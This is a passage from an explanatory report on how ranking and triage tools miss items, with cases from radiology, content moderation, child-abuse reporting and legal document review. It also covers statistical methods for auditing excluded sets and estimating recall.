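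Studies at other hospitals conflict. Thompson and colleagues list one with a significant saving of 12 minutes and two with smaller savings that were not significant. For clots found on scans ordered for another reason, one hospital's median time to report fell from 7,772 minutes (more than five days) to 148, while another hospital found no significant change. A large saving is possible only where scans would otherwise wait a long time.

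An alert may achieve little if it doesn't change the order of the queue. Health Imaging reported that pop-up notifications about suspected brain bleeds had no effect on waiting times at a medical centre in Dallas. Moving the scans up the radiologists' worklists cut the wait from 15.75 minutes to 12.01.

#### A trial of earlier reading

Faster reading is useful only if it leads to faster treatment. LungIMPACT, a randomised trial at five English hospital trusts, tested this on chest X-rays that family doctors requested between July 2023 and December 2024. Software flagged abnormal X-rays for radiologists to read first. University Hospitals Birmingham's *AI driven technology does not speed up lung cancer diagnosis* reports that the median time to a radiologist's report fell from 47 hours to 34.

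In a trial covering 93,326 chest X-rays and 558 lung cancers, AI prioritisation did not get patients a diagnosis significantly sooner. The median time from X-ray to diagnosis was 44 days with prioritisation and 46 without, according to Patient Safety Learning's *AI found to not speed up lung cancer diagnosis*. ReachMD's *AI Chest X-Ray Prioritization Did Not Shorten Lung Cancer Pathway* (2026) reports that the median time to a CT scan, the usual next test, was 53 days in both groups. Treatment times and the stage of the cancer at diagnosis were also similar.

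This is unsurprising, because saving 13 hours shortens a 46-day path by about 1%, and patients still had to wait for CT scans and clinic appointments. AuntMinnie's *Study finds that AI fails to speed lung cancer diagnosis* quotes the trial researchers' conclusion that hospitals should not use software to reorder chest X-rays "in this context". The result doesn't rule out a benefit for strokes or lung clots, where treatment can follow within the hour. For the same reason, waiting an extra hour or two for a report probably does little harm to a patient whose lung cancer wasn't flagged, but it can seriously harm one whose stroke wasn't.

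### User reports that expire

Online platforms often close old items when a queue is overloaded. If the hospital in the overload example read unflagged scans oldest first and closed any that had waited 48 hours, closures would begin after nine or ten days. From then on, about two scans an hour would expire unread. The backlog would level off at around 460 scans, and the queue would look stable even though the staff still couldn't keep up.

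Meta had a rule that automatically closed reports from Facebook users if no moderator reviewed them within 48 hours. *Image of gender-based violence* (2023), a decision by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation, concerns a post from Iraq that showed a Syrian activist with injuries from a beating. The caption joked that she deserved it. In February 2023, a user reported the post three times. Meta ranks reports by signals that include how widely a post is spreading and how severe the suspected violation is. No moderator reviewed the three reports in time, so the system closed them.

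By the time of the reports, the post had been up for nearly two years and had about 20,000 views. A ranking that favours fast-spreading posts may well put such an old post near the bottom, though the decision doesn't give the post's rank. The user then appealed to the Oversight Board. Meta examined the post only after the Board chose the case, then concluded that it broke the rules on bullying and harassment and removed it.

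The Board worried that Meta might not be prioritising this type of violation for review. One case can't establish that, and Meta did not answer the Board's request for regional figures on how it enforces the policy. The Board also selects its cases rather than sampling them at random, so its decisions can show that such misses happen but not how often.

A second case involved an Instagram post that denied the Holocaust. Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board raises concerns over automated moderation of hate speech* reports that users flagged it six times after it appeared in September 2020. For four of those reports, Meta's systems either judged the post acceptable or closed the report automatically. Meta had begun closing reports automatically early in the COVID-19 pandemic to give its moderators more time for high-risk ones, and it later closed a user's appeal under the same policy. Moderators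 read the other two reports and also judged the post acceptable, so reading every report might not have caught it.

### Child-abuse reports that look alike

Platforms in the United States must report child sexual abuse material they become aware of to the CyberTipline, a national clearing house that passes reports on to police. *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Stanford Internet Observatory, 2024) found that officers had far more reports than they could investigate and struggled to tell which were urgent. Two reports that each describe a person uploading a single image may look the same, even if one leads nowhere and the other leads to a child whom the uploader is currently abusing. Better ranking software can't solve this unless platforms supply more information.

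Evidence can also be lost while a report waits, because platforms don't keep the underlying data forever. In May 2024, Congress extended the required preservation period from 90 days to one year. This gives investigators more time to reach a low-ranked report, although a child may remain in danger in the meantime. The same law requires platforms to report more types of offence, which adds to the queue.

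### Remedies and what they cost

The most direct remedy is more reading time. In the example with nine arrivals an hour, raising capacity from ten scans an hour to 11 cuts the wait for unflagged scans from 66 minutes to 29. Flagged scans are also read slightly sooner. This takes 10% more of a radiologist's time, which many hospitals can't find. They can at least estimate which patients a triage tool will delay before they switch it on. Software in the FDA's *Catalog of Regulatory Science Tools to Help Assess New Medical Devices*, published in May 2026, simulates the time saved and the delays for different conditions.

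#### Priority that rises with waiting time

An organisation with a fixed staff can raise an item's priority the longer it waits, which engineers call ageing. In one simple version, the radiologist treats each flagged scan as if it had arrived 30 minutes earlier, then reads all scans in order of arrival. A flagged scan can then overtake only the unflagged scans that arrived in the 30 minutes before it.

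In the nine-an-hour example, this limits the average wait for unflagged scans to 60 minutes, instead of 66, but flagged scans now wait at least 30 minutes on average, instead of seven. These limits follow because the two averages can't differ by more than the head start, and the average over all scans is still 54 minutes. For strokes, the shorter wait for unflagged scans doesn't justify the longer wait for flagged ones. A longer head start, or a rule that promotes a scan only after several hours, protects flagged scans better but does less for an urgent scan that the tool missed.

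Ageing also can't make up for a lack of capacity. With 12 arrivals an hour and a 30-minute head start, flagged scans would be waiting about an hour by the end of an eight-hour shift that began with an empty queue, compared with eight minutes without ageing. The rule prevents low-ranked items from being stuck forever, but every item is then read late.

#### Reserved capacity

Reviewers can also set aside a fixed share of reading time for low-ranked items. In the overloaded queue ranked by score, two unflagged scans an hour are never read. If the radiologist reserves one reading in ten for one of these scans, chosen at random, each has about a 50% chance of being read. Two scans an hour still go unread, because each reserved reading displaces a higher-ranked scan.

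The better the ranking, the more relevant items reviewers give up by reserving time for low-ranked ones. Suppose 5% of the displaced scans are relevant, compared with 1% of the lowest-ranked scans. For every 100 reserved readings, reviewers then find one relevant scan and give up five. The organisation accepts this net loss of four so that no type of item is certain to go unread. If it picks the items at random, it also gains evidence about what the ranking misses. Reserved capacity makes more sense when the scores are unreliable or when a low-ranked item could be very serious. For example, a platform could reserve some moderators' time for reports that are about to expire.

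#### A record of every item closed unread

An organisation that closes items automatically should record them separately from items that a person read and rejected. If both appear in the log as "closed, no action", nobody can count how many went unread. A useful entry would include the item's score, how long it waited, the rule that closed it, and details such as its language or type. With such records, Meta could compare how often reports of each kind of violation expire, to answer the Board's concern about whether it neglects a particular kind.

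Storing these entries costs little. Keeping the items themselves for later checking is harder, because they may contain medical images, private messages or illegal material that the organisation has a duty to protect or delete. The figures may also embarrass the organisation or help someone suing it. Telling people that nobody read their reports would probably bring complaints and repeat reports, adding to the queue, but it would also give them a reason to appeal.

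## Why the misses go unnoticed

Reviewers see only what the tool shows them, and an organisation's records mostly describe what reviewers saw. Organisations usually rely on these two sources to find out what a tool misses, so they can be misled. If they then retrain the tool on those records, it can keep missing the same kinds of items indefinitely.

### What reviewers can see

Reviewers in the running example would see the same 800 relevant items whether the tool had missed 200 others or 2,000. The lawyers in the STAIRS experiment, who believed they had most of the relevant documents, also couldn't tell from what they had retrieved how much they had missed.

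The same problem arises within a single item when software summarises it. A doctor who reads a summary instead of the patient's record sees only the facts the software selected. The doctor can check a statement in the summary by looking it up in the record, but checking for omissions means reading the whole record, which the summary was meant to make unnecessary.

Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026), in *OmitEHR*, looked for omissions in 25 hospital-stay summaries written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They trained a model on 5,000 past admissions to predict which sentences in a patient's notes a doctor's summary would cover. For each AI summary, they took the 100 highest-scoring sentences and had a language model check which the summary left out. Two doctors then independently reviewed the top ten candidates. In 24 of the 25 summaries, the doctors agreed on at least one clinically meaningful omission,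 and the average was 2.8 per summary.

The doctors may have been too ready to accept candidates. The test included no decoys, such as sentences that the summary did cover, and each candidate came with an AI-written explanation of its context. The doctors also disagreed on 70 of the 250 candidates, nearly as many as the 71 they both accepted.

But the count also leaves out any omission outside the top ten. When the researchers had a language model pick the important sentences instead, the doctors agreed on an omission in only 12 of the same 25 summaries. A hospital using that method might have thought about half of its summaries were complete. To count every omission, the doctors would have had to read about 580 sentences per admission.

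In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians commented on 147 summaries written by an early version of GPT-4. They pointed out 46 omissions and only five false statements, and the count of omissions includes only those they noticed. Many omissions may matter little. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, a study of 100 visits, found that individual errors had a low potential for harm on average.

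Using a second AI model to check the summary doesn't solve the problem. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) gave AI checkers pairs of medical notes that were identical except for one planted error. When the error was a false or altered statement, the checkers scored the flawed note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs, depending on their design. When it was an omission, they did so in 50% to 63% of pairs, and guessing would give 50%. They did better when they first listed the facts in the consultation and then looked for each one in the note, but the more sensitive of two such methods still caught only 37% of the notes with an omission. In another experiment the paper cites, physicians caught planted omissions about as often as factual errors, so people may not share this weakness.

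### How a "normal" label affects the reader

Reviewers can also overlook a relevant item because the tool's output indicates that there is nothing to find. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) had radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays on four occasions, at least a month apart, and decide whether each patient needed a CT scan. The first time, the radiologists had no AI result. The other three times, they saw labels that they believed came from AI but that the researchers had chosen. Four of the X-rays labelled "Normal" showed lung cancer.

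The radiologists missed an estimated 2.7% of these cancers without a label and between 20.7% and 33.0% with the false label. The 20.7% figure came from the session in which the supposed AI also drew a box around the suspicious area on images it labelled abnormal. The researchers suggest that the boxes saved effort, leaving the radiologists more attention for the other images.

The pilot's analysis covered only five radiologists, so each figure rests on 20 readings. Correct labels made the radiologists more accurate, so the experiment doesn't show that AI assistance is harmful overall.

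Other studies have mixed results. Bernstein and colleagues cite an earlier mammography experiment by Alberdi and colleagues, in which readers recognised 21% of cancers that software had failed to mark, compared with 46% for readers without software. In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, readers followed the AI in 70% of the cases where it missed an abnormality, though that figure doesn't show how many they would have missed anyway. But *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* found that second readers were more likely to overturn a wrong first opinion from AI than one from a person. The effect of a label therefore seems to depend on how much readers trust its source.

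A radiologist who sees that the software found nothing may read the scan less carefully, so leaving every scan in the queue is a weaker safeguard than it seems. A hospital could hide the software's result until the radiologist has recorded an opinion, but the radiologist would then lose some of the help that correct results provide.

### Verification bias

Records also mislead, because an organisation usually learns whether an item was relevant only if someone examined it, and people mostly examine items the tool selected. The resulting error is called verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the PSA blood test for prostate cancer as a typical example. Doctors recommend a biopsy only for men whose result is above a threshold, so they know little about how many men below it have cancer.

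In the running example, suppose auditors check a random 1,800 of the 90,000 excluded items and find four relevant ones. Each checked item represents 50 excluded items.

| | Relevant | Not relevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected by the tool and read | 800 | 9,200 | 10,000 |
| Excluded by the tool and checked | 4 | 1,796 | 1,800 |
| Excluded items, estimated by weighting | 200 | 89,800 | 90,000 |

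Simply counting the relevant items on record gives 804, of which the tool selected 800, for an apparent recall of 99.5%. Weighting each of the other four by 50 gives 200 misses and a recall of 800 ÷ 1,000 = 80%.

The unweighted records also greatly understate the share of irrelevant items the tool excludes. In those records the share is 1,796 of 10,996 (16%), but the true share is 89,800 of 99,000 (91%). Precision is 8% with or without weighting, because people read every item the tool selected.

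#### The Begg and Greenes correction

*Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure* describes a standard correction by Begg and Greenes, which assumes that unchecked items are relevant at the same rate as checked items with the same tool result. Here, the auditors found four relevant items among the 1,800 they checked. Applying that rate to the 88,200 unchecked items gives an estimate of 196 more relevant items, for a total of 200 again.

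The correction is valid only if relevant and irrelevant items with the same tool result and other recorded characteristics are equally likely to be checked. Random selection guarantees this. If auditors instead pick items that look suspicious, the checked items will probably include too many relevant ones, and the correction will overstate the number of misses.

Auditors can sample some kinds of item at a higher rate than others, provided they estimate the misses for each kind separately. Suppose a tool excludes 10,000 finance items, of which 150 are relevant, and 80,000 items from other departments, of which 50 are relevant. Auditors check 1,000 of the finance items and find 15 relevant ones, then check 1,600 of the others and find one. Scaling up each sample separately gives 150 + 50 = 200 misses, which is correct. Pooling the samples gives 16 ÷ 2,600 × 90,000 = 554 misses, which makes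 recall appear to be 59% instead of 80%.

The correction also becomes unreliable when the auditors find few misses, a problem noted in the title of the PSA paper. If they had checked only 450 of the 90,000 items at random, they would have had a 37% chance of finding nothing relevant and so calculating a corrected recall of 100%.

*PinSieve* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a live system at Pinterest that uses this kind of weighting. The software scores posts that simpler filters couldn't settle, passes the low-scoring ones and sends the rest to reviewers. Staff also audit a sample of the passed posts. The system records each post's chance of being selected for audit, and an audited post that had a one-in-50 chance counts as 50 posts in the estimated miss rate. An organisation that doesn't record these chances at the time may be unable to work out the weights later.

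### The pulmonary embolism evaluation

Ambrogio, Verdon and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Evaluation of a Commercial AI Software for Incidental Findings*, tested Aidoc software on 5,042 CT scans from a London hospital trust. The software is designed to detect pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs) on scans that doctors ordered for other reasons. It flagged 93 scans. Radiologists who didn't know the software's results reviewed all 93 and a random sample of 107 (about 2.2%) of the unflagged scans. They confirmed clots on 81 of the flagged scans. One of the 107 unflagged scans was unusable, and three of the other 106 showed clots that the software had missed.

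The study reports recall of 81 ÷ 84 = 96.4%, both for the reviewed scans and for the whole collection. The figure for the whole collection is correct only if the 4,842 unflagged scans nobody reviewed were all clear, as the study assumed. If three in 106 unflagged scans contain a clot, the software missed about 140 clots in all, and recall was 81 ÷ 221, or 37%. The next table shows how weighting the sample changes the other figures.

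| Measure | Reported for all scans | With the sample weighted |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged scans that had a clot (precision) | 87.1% | 87.1% |
| Clots that the software flagged (recall) | 96.4% | 37% |
| Clot-free scans that it left unflagged | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Unflagged scans that were clear | 99.9% | 97.2% |
| All scans with a clot (prevalence) | 1.6% | 4.4% |

The limited review hardly affects the first and third rows. It doesn't affect the finding that the software flagged 11 clots missing from the original hospital reports, since radiologists confirmed each one. Recall and prevalence change most, because both depend on the number of clots in the scans nobody reviewed.

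The 37% is very uncertain because it rests on three missed clots. The study's 95% interval for the share of unflagged scans that were clear, 91.9% to 99.1%, corresponds to recall between about 17% and 65%. A prevalence of 4.4% would also be higher than the 1.0% to 4.0% found in the other studies that Ambrogio and colleagues cite. The trust treats many cancer patients, who are more prone to these clots, but the sample may also have contained unusually many misses by chance. If the true prevalence were 2.6%, the average in an analysis of 12 earlier studies, recall would be about 62%.

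The researchers acknowledge that they may have undercounted the missed clots because they reviewed so few negatives. They say other studies of this software reviewed a similarly small share, so a buyer comparing published recall figures should check how each study treated the unread scans.

### Retraining on reviewed items

Organisations retrain their tools as new material arrives, often using their reviewers' latest decisions. If reviewers never reached one kind of relevant item, such as the holiday emails in the bribery example, the new training data won't contain it. If they read a few irrelevant holiday emails, the model may learn to score the relevant ones even lower. Testing the new model on other reviewed items would not reveal the problem, because those items have the same gap.

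#### A model of the feedback loop

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) analysed such a loop mathematically in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*. Predictive policing software uses crime records to decide which neighbourhoods to send patrols to. The patrols record the crimes they discover, and the software uses those records for its next prediction. In a review tool, kinds of item correspond to the neighbourhoods, and reading items corresponds to patrolling.

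Their model has one officer and two neighbourhoods, A and B. Each day the software sends the officer to one of them at random, with probability equal to that neighbourhood's share of the incidents recorded so far. If the officer encounters a crime, that neighbourhood's count goes up by one. They assume that the officer discovers crime at its true rate, that the software uses only the counts, and, at first, that nobody else reports crimes.

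Suppose the officer encounters crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B, and each neighbourhood starts with half of the records. On average, B will supply 11 ÷ 21 = 52.4% of the new records. When B has 80% of the records, it gets 80% of the visits and supplies an average of 81.5% of the new records. B's expected share of new records is always slightly larger than its share of existing ones, so its share tends to rise. Ensign and colleagues prove that B eventually gets practically all the visits, although its share of the crime is only 52.4%. If the two crime rates are equal, the final split depends on chance and on the starting records, and the software doesn't correct it to match the equal rates.

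Crimes that residents report reduce the effect, because these records don't depend on where the officer goes. If the software gives reported and discovered crimes equal weight, B's final share of visits is 53.6% under the researchers' formula, close to the correct figure. This result assumes that residents report crime at its true rate in both places, but the researchers note considerable evidence that reporting varies by area and type of crime.

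They also ran simulations with data from Oakland, California. Between the two neighbourhoods with the most recorded incidents, the correct split would have sent 56.7% of patrols to the first. When the model used only discovered crimes, it ended up sending all of them there. In a similar simulation, the allocations from PredPol, a commercial program, fluctuated wildly from run to run and did not settle at the correct split.

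#### Objections to the model

One could object to the goal of sending patrols in proportion to crime. If the police wanted to discover as many crimes as possible, they would be right to always go to B. Likewise, a review team with limited time could argue that it should read whichever kind of item is most often relevant. But this argument is weaker when the neglected items matter in their own right, as scans from a small group of patients do. It also assumes that the tool has correctly identified which kind is most often relevant.

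In the model, the software eventually identifies the neighbourhood with more crime because the officer keeps making occasional visits to both. When a tool has a strict cut-off, no one reviews the items below it, so a wrong ranking can last. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) proves that a model retrained only on accepted cases can end up arbitrarily far from the solution it would reach with labels for every case.

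The model is also very simple, and Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that real software may use more than counts. Their remedy is to discard records from each place in proportion to how often the police visit it. If 90% of patrols go to A, the software ignores 90% of the crimes discovered there and 10% of those discovered in B. They acknowledge that this may fail if recorded crime doesn't track actual crime. The remedy is closely related to the weighting that corrects verification bias, and it too requires some visits to both places.

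#### Retraining at Pinterest

Retraining on selected feedback can still be better than not retraining. Gao and colleagues simulated monthly updates with six months of Pinterest's data. They measured the share of low-quality posts that the model scored in the bottom half, which the system would pass without review. This share averaged 21.7% without retraining and 17.7% when they retrained on a random, representative selection of the labelled posts. It was 13.3% when they added recent and borderline posts but kept the overall mix close to normal traffic.

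One method, retraining the model on posts it was known to have misjudged, did much worse than random sorting in a test on the final month. It put 72% of the low-quality posts in the bottom half of the ranking, where random sorting would have put about 50%. The researchers attribute this to distortions in which labels the system had observed.

### Sending random items to reviewers

An organisation can break the loop by reserving some reading time for items chosen at random from the whole collection and retraining the model on the reviewers' labels, which identify low scores that were wrong. Reviewers shouldn't know which items were chosen at random, since they might read those the tool had rejected less carefully.

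Finding missed items by random sampling means reading many irrelevant ones. In the running example, only one in 450 excluded items is relevant. At a minute per item, each relevant example takes 7.5 hours to find on average, and ten take 75 hours. If the tool missed all 50 items about one incident, finding one of them takes an average of 1,800 random items, or 30 hours. The rare kinds of item most needed to train the model therefore take the longest to find.

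Sampling more heavily where misses seem likely reduces the amount of review needed, as long as every item keeps some chance of selection and the system records that chance. But if the chances are very unequal, one reviewer's mistake can distort the result, because a selected item that had a one-in-1,000 chance counts as 1,000 items. Gao and colleagues limit the largest weights in their estimates for this or a similar reason, since extreme weights make any estimate unstable.

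Random selection isn't always the best way to choose training examples. *Prioritize, Don't Decide* (2026), an audit of software that ranks job applicants' CVs, simulated several ways of choosing which CVs a hiring committee should label. By the end of the simulation, the committee had to read 69% of the CVs with random labelling and 82% when it labelled those the model was least sure about. But random labelling left 3% to 4% of the relevant CVs unread, while labelling the uncertain ones left none. Without any labelling, the committee would have read 65%, so labelling saved work only when the committee labelled relatively few CVs.

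In some fields, reviewers need more than the item itself to tell whether rejecting it was a mistake. A recruiter can judge a rejected CV in a few minutes, but can find out how well the applicant would have done the job only by hiring them. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* gives the example of bail, where a court must release defendants to observe whether they reoffend before trial. Releasing some at random would provide the missing outcomes, but it could put other people at risk.

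## Auditing the excluded set with a random sample

An auditor can estimate how many relevant items a tool has missed by drawing a random sample from the excluded set and having people read it. Lawyers call this an elusion test. The auditor doesn't need to know how the tool works, and every excluded item has the same chance of selection, however low its score. The main difficulty is that the estimate is imprecise, because relevant items are so rare in the excluded set that even a large sample contains only a few.

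### The procedure

The steps below largely follow a model protocol for legal reviews by Grossman and Cormack, which they adapted from a court order.

1. Define every item that the review should have considered. This list should come from the source systems, because the tool has no record of a mailbox that nobody copied. (Grossman and Cormack's protocol assumes that someone has already checked the collection for completeness.)
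2. List the items that nobody read, with the reason for each, such as a keyword filter, a low score or a file the software couldn't open.
3. Draw items from the list with a random number generator, and keep a record of its settings so that someone else can repeat the draw.
4. Mix in items that reviewers have already read, some that they marked relevant and some that they marked irrelevant. Shuffle everything and hide the scores and earlier decisions.
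5. Have people who know the subject judge every item, using the same definition of relevance as the original reviewers.
6. Have another expert settle doubtful cases, also without seeing the tool's decision.
7. Scale up the result for each group of items to estimate the number of misses and the recall.
8. Find out why the tool missed each relevant item in the sample.

Step 4 matters because assessors who know that the tool rejected every item in front of them will expect to find nothing. In the running example, an auditor could mix 1,800 excluded items with 400 of the 800 relevant items that reviewers found and 400 of the 9,200 false alarms. About one item in six would then be relevant. Assessors would have 800 more items to read, but rereading those items would also check the original reviewers' decisions.

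As an example of step 8, suppose the sample comes from the bribery case and contains four relevant emails. Three are near-copies of emails reviewers have already read. The fourth matters more than those three because it mentions a free holiday that nobody knew about. If the auditor read one excluded email in 50, this sample suggests that the excluded set contains about 50 holiday emails, though the true number could be from one to about 280. The auditor can now search the excluded set for the hotel's name. Grossman and Cormack recommend such targeted searches because a review that leaves out a whole class of important documents is deficient even if its recall is high. Any relevant emails the search finds will raise recall, but the auditor needs a new random sample to measure the new figure.

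### Four relevant items in a sample of 1,800

In the running example, the auditors found four relevant items in a random sample of 1,800 of the 90,000 excluded items. Each represents 50 excluded items, so the auditors estimated 200 misses and 80% recall. Another sample of the same size could easily have given a different estimate. If there are in fact 200 misses, each has a 2% chance of being in the sample. About one sample in seven will then contain either fewer than two misses, which gives an estimate of at most 50, or more than seven, which gives an estimate of at least 400.

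A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. Here it runs from about 55 to 510 misses. If the tool had missed 55 relevant items, a sample would have only a 2.5% chance of containing four or more of them, and if it had missed 510, a sample would have only a 2.5% chance of containing four or fewer. Recall therefore lies between 61% (800 ÷ 1,310) and 94% (800 ÷ 855).

A larger sample narrows the interval, but slowly. The table assumes that one in every 450 items in each sample is relevant and that each item takes a minute to read.

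| Sample | Relevant items in it | Misses, 95% interval | Recall, 95% interval | Hours of reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 450 | 1 | 5 to 1,110 | 42% to 99% | 7.5 |
| 1,800 | 4 | 55 to 510 | 61% to 94% | 30 |
| 7,200 | 16 | 115 to 325 | 71% to 87% | 120 |

These are "exact" intervals, which contain the true value at least 95% of the time. Thulin (2013), in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, contrasts them with approximate intervals, which are shorter but contain some true values less than 95% of the time. The simplest approximation, found in many textbooks, works badly with so few relevant items. For the sample of 1,800 it gives 4 to 396 misses, which omits the highest quarter of the exact range.

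Many auditors instead choose a sample size from an online calculator, which recommends about 2,400 items for a margin of error of two percentage points at 95% confidence. Grossman and Cormack call the reasoning behind this specious, because the two points are a share of all the items in the set. In the example, two per cent of 90,000 items is 1,800, nine times the number of misses. The actual interval will be much narrower if the sample contains few relevant items, but auditors can't calculate it until the assessors have finished. *Binomial Confidence Intervals for Rare Events* (McGrath and Burke, 2024) stresses the importance of defining the margin relative to the size of the proportion. For 200 misses, a relative margin of 50% either way would mean a range of 100 to 300.

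### A sample with no relevant items

If the sample of 1,800 contains nothing relevant, the estimate is zero misses and 100% recall. But if there were 100 misses, a sample of this size would still have a 13% chance of containing none of them (0.98¹⁰⁰).

The rule of three gives an upper limit. When a random sample of *n* items contains no relevant ones, the auditor can be 95% confident that the share of relevant items in the whole set is at most about 3 ÷ *n*. The rule comes from asking what share *p* would leave only a 5% chance of an empty sample:

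(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

For 1,800 items the limit is 0.17%, or 150 of the 90,000, so recall is at least 800 ÷ 950 = 84%. For a sample of 1,600 with no relevant items, Grossman and Cormack give a limit of 0.23%, while the rule of three gives 0.19%. Their limit is higher because they use the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of error instead of 5%.

Some organisations accept a review only if the sample contains no relevant documents. Dimm, who develops review software, analysed this test in *Confirming Recall Adequacy With Unbiased Multi-Stage Acceptance Testing* (Dimm, 2017). With 1% prevalence, a sample of about 1,200 rejects nearly every review with recall below 70%, but it also rejects most good reviews. By Dimm's formula, a review with 90% recall has only a 29% chance of passing, and a review needs recall above 94% to be more likely to pass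 than fail. An assessor can also turn a fail into a pass by marking one borderline document irrelevant.

### Low elusion with low recall

An auditor can't convert elusion into recall without knowing how many relevant items reviewers found:

recall = found ÷ (found + elusion × items left unread)

*There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR*, published by ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, gives an example with two reviews. In each, the tool leaves 100,000 documents unread, and a random sample of 383 of them contains five relevant ones. Elusion, the share of unread documents that are relevant, is therefore estimated at 1.3% in both, with an interval equivalent to 400 to 3,000 missed documents. In the first review, lawyers had found 30,000 relevant documents, so recall is between 91% and 99%. In the second, they had found only 4,000, so recall is between 57%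 and 91%.

People nevertheless mistake 3% elusion for 97% recall. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* (Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, 2026) calls this a common error and gives an example in which elusion is 5% and recall is 55%.

The formula can also help an auditor choose a sample size. In the second ACEDS review, recall of at least 75% would mean at most 4,000 ÷ 0.75 − 4,000 = 1,333 misses, or 1.33% of the unread documents. If the auditor expects the true share to be about half that, a sample of 1,078 unread documents is large enough. Finding seven or fewer relevant documents in the sample would show that the true share is below 1.33%.

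### Uncertainty about the number found

All these calculations treat the number of relevant items found as certain. In practice, reviewers make mistakes when judging relevance, and some methods use an estimate from another sample instead of a count.

#### Dimm's argument on eRecall

One such method is called eRecall. The auditor estimates the total number of relevant items from a random sample of the whole collection, then estimates the misses from a sample of the excluded set:

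eRecall = 1 − (estimated misses ÷ estimated total)

Dimm argues in *eRecall* that the method requires as much reading as estimating recall directly for an equally certain result, even though two samples of about 385 documents seem to be enough. The method divides one uncertain number by another, which can produce a much larger error than either has alone. Dimm cites simulations by Grossman and Cormack in which, at 1% prevalence, estimates from 770 documents were often wrong by 25 percentage points or more.

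The eRecall estimate can even be negative, which is impossible for true recall. Suppose an auditor of the running example draws 385 items from the whole collection and finds one relevant, then draws 385 from the excluded set and finds two. The estimates are then 260 relevant items in the whole collection and 468 in the excluded set, so eRecall is minus 80%. In *Defining Effectiveness in One-Phase Technology-Assisted Review*, Lewis, Gray and colleagues (2023) describe a "remarkable array" of competing recall formulas and discuss how to deal with logically impossible estimates.

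Less extreme cases are harder to notice. In an example from Ahmadia and colleagues, an estimated 10,000 of 500,000 documents are relevant, based on a first random sample. A second sample, of 1,500 excluded documents, contains ten relevant ones, for an estimated 3,290 misses and 67% recall. They give a 95% interval of 41% to 83%, which is too narrow because it treats the 10,000 as exact. If the first sample also had 1,500 documents, the true total could be as low as 6,800. With the same 3,290 misses, recall would then be 52%, before allowing for any error in the second sample.

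#### Errors in the original review

The running example avoids this problem because reviewers read all 10,000 selected items and recognise every relevant one. Real reviewers accept some irrelevant items and reject some relevant ones. To account for both errors, an auditor following Grossman and Cormack's protocol draws 400 documents that reviewers marked relevant, 400 that they marked irrelevant, and 1,600 that the ranking excluded. If the team used a keyword filter, the auditor draws another 1,600 from the documents it removed. One expert then judges all the sampled documents without knowing which group each came from.

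ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, by a consultant who advises plaintiffs, uses invented figures to show how much the extra groups can change the result.

| | Marked relevant | Marked irrelevant | Unread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 250,000 | 750,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Sample | 500 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Relevant in the sample | 450 | 200 | 40 |
| Estimated relevant documents | 225,000 | 300,000 | 80,000 |

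An auditor who sampled only the unread documents would estimate recall at 250,000 ÷ 330,000 = 76%. Using all three samples lowers the estimate to 225,000 ÷ 605,000 = 37%. The example is extreme because it assumes that reviewers rejected more relevant documents than they accepted.

Tests on a real lawsuit also found large differences. O'Halloran, McManus and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology-Assisted Review*, studied 169,000 documents from Irish litigation over the collapse of an insurance company. Ten barristers reviewed them for ten groups of requests, using two different tools. For one of the tools, the researchers estimated recall in two ways: with the elusion test that its provider recommended, and with a blind sample that also included documents the barristers had read. ACEDS lists five of the results:

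| Recall by elusion test | Recall by blind sample of all groups |
|---|---|
| 94% | 65% |
| 91% | 55% |
| 89% | 69% |
| 67% | 42% |
| 40% | 24% |

O'Halloran and colleagues call the elusion results inconsistent and improbably high. Two of them, Grossman and Cormack, developed the rival tool, which did better in the study. The five pairs may also be the most striking ones. But the direction of the gap is easy to explain, because an elusion test counts as correct every document that reviewers accepted and leaves out the relevant ones they wrongly rejected. The same omission explains the 100% recall that a routine check reported in the opioid comparison.

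The figure from the blind sample includes human errors as well as the tool's misses, so a low figure doesn't prove that the tool is bad. Keeping the groups separate shows how many documents were lost to each. In the ACEDS example, improving the ranking could recover at most the 80,000 unread documents, while better reading could recover 300,000.

### The cost of a precise figure

Suppose an organisation wants to know recall to within five percentage points, and expects it to be about 80%. The standard formula gives the number of relevant items that a random sample must contain:

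1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 0.05² = 246

(The 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence.) The auditor doesn't know in advance which items are relevant, so at 1% prevalence, finding 246 relevant ones means drawing about 24,600 items at random from the whole collection. Reading them at a minute each would take 410 hours, two and a half times as long as the review itself. At 10% prevalence, 2,460 items would be enough.

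The formula assumes a collection much larger than the sample. In the running example, which has only 1,000 relevant items, about 20,000 random items would be enough. An auditor who treats the 800 found items as certain and samples only the excluded set can also use a smaller sample. Both sample sizes are still far above 1,800.

Lawyers often quote a requirement of 385 relevant documents instead of 246, because 385 is enough even in the least favourable case, recall of 50%. If 1% of documents are relevant, finding 385 takes a random sample of about 38,500, which Yang, Lewis and Frieder (2021) call too expensive in many settings. They describe an alternative in which the tool selects some items at random during the review, so that reviewers' decisions on them also help train the model and estimate recall. This makes the review less efficient.

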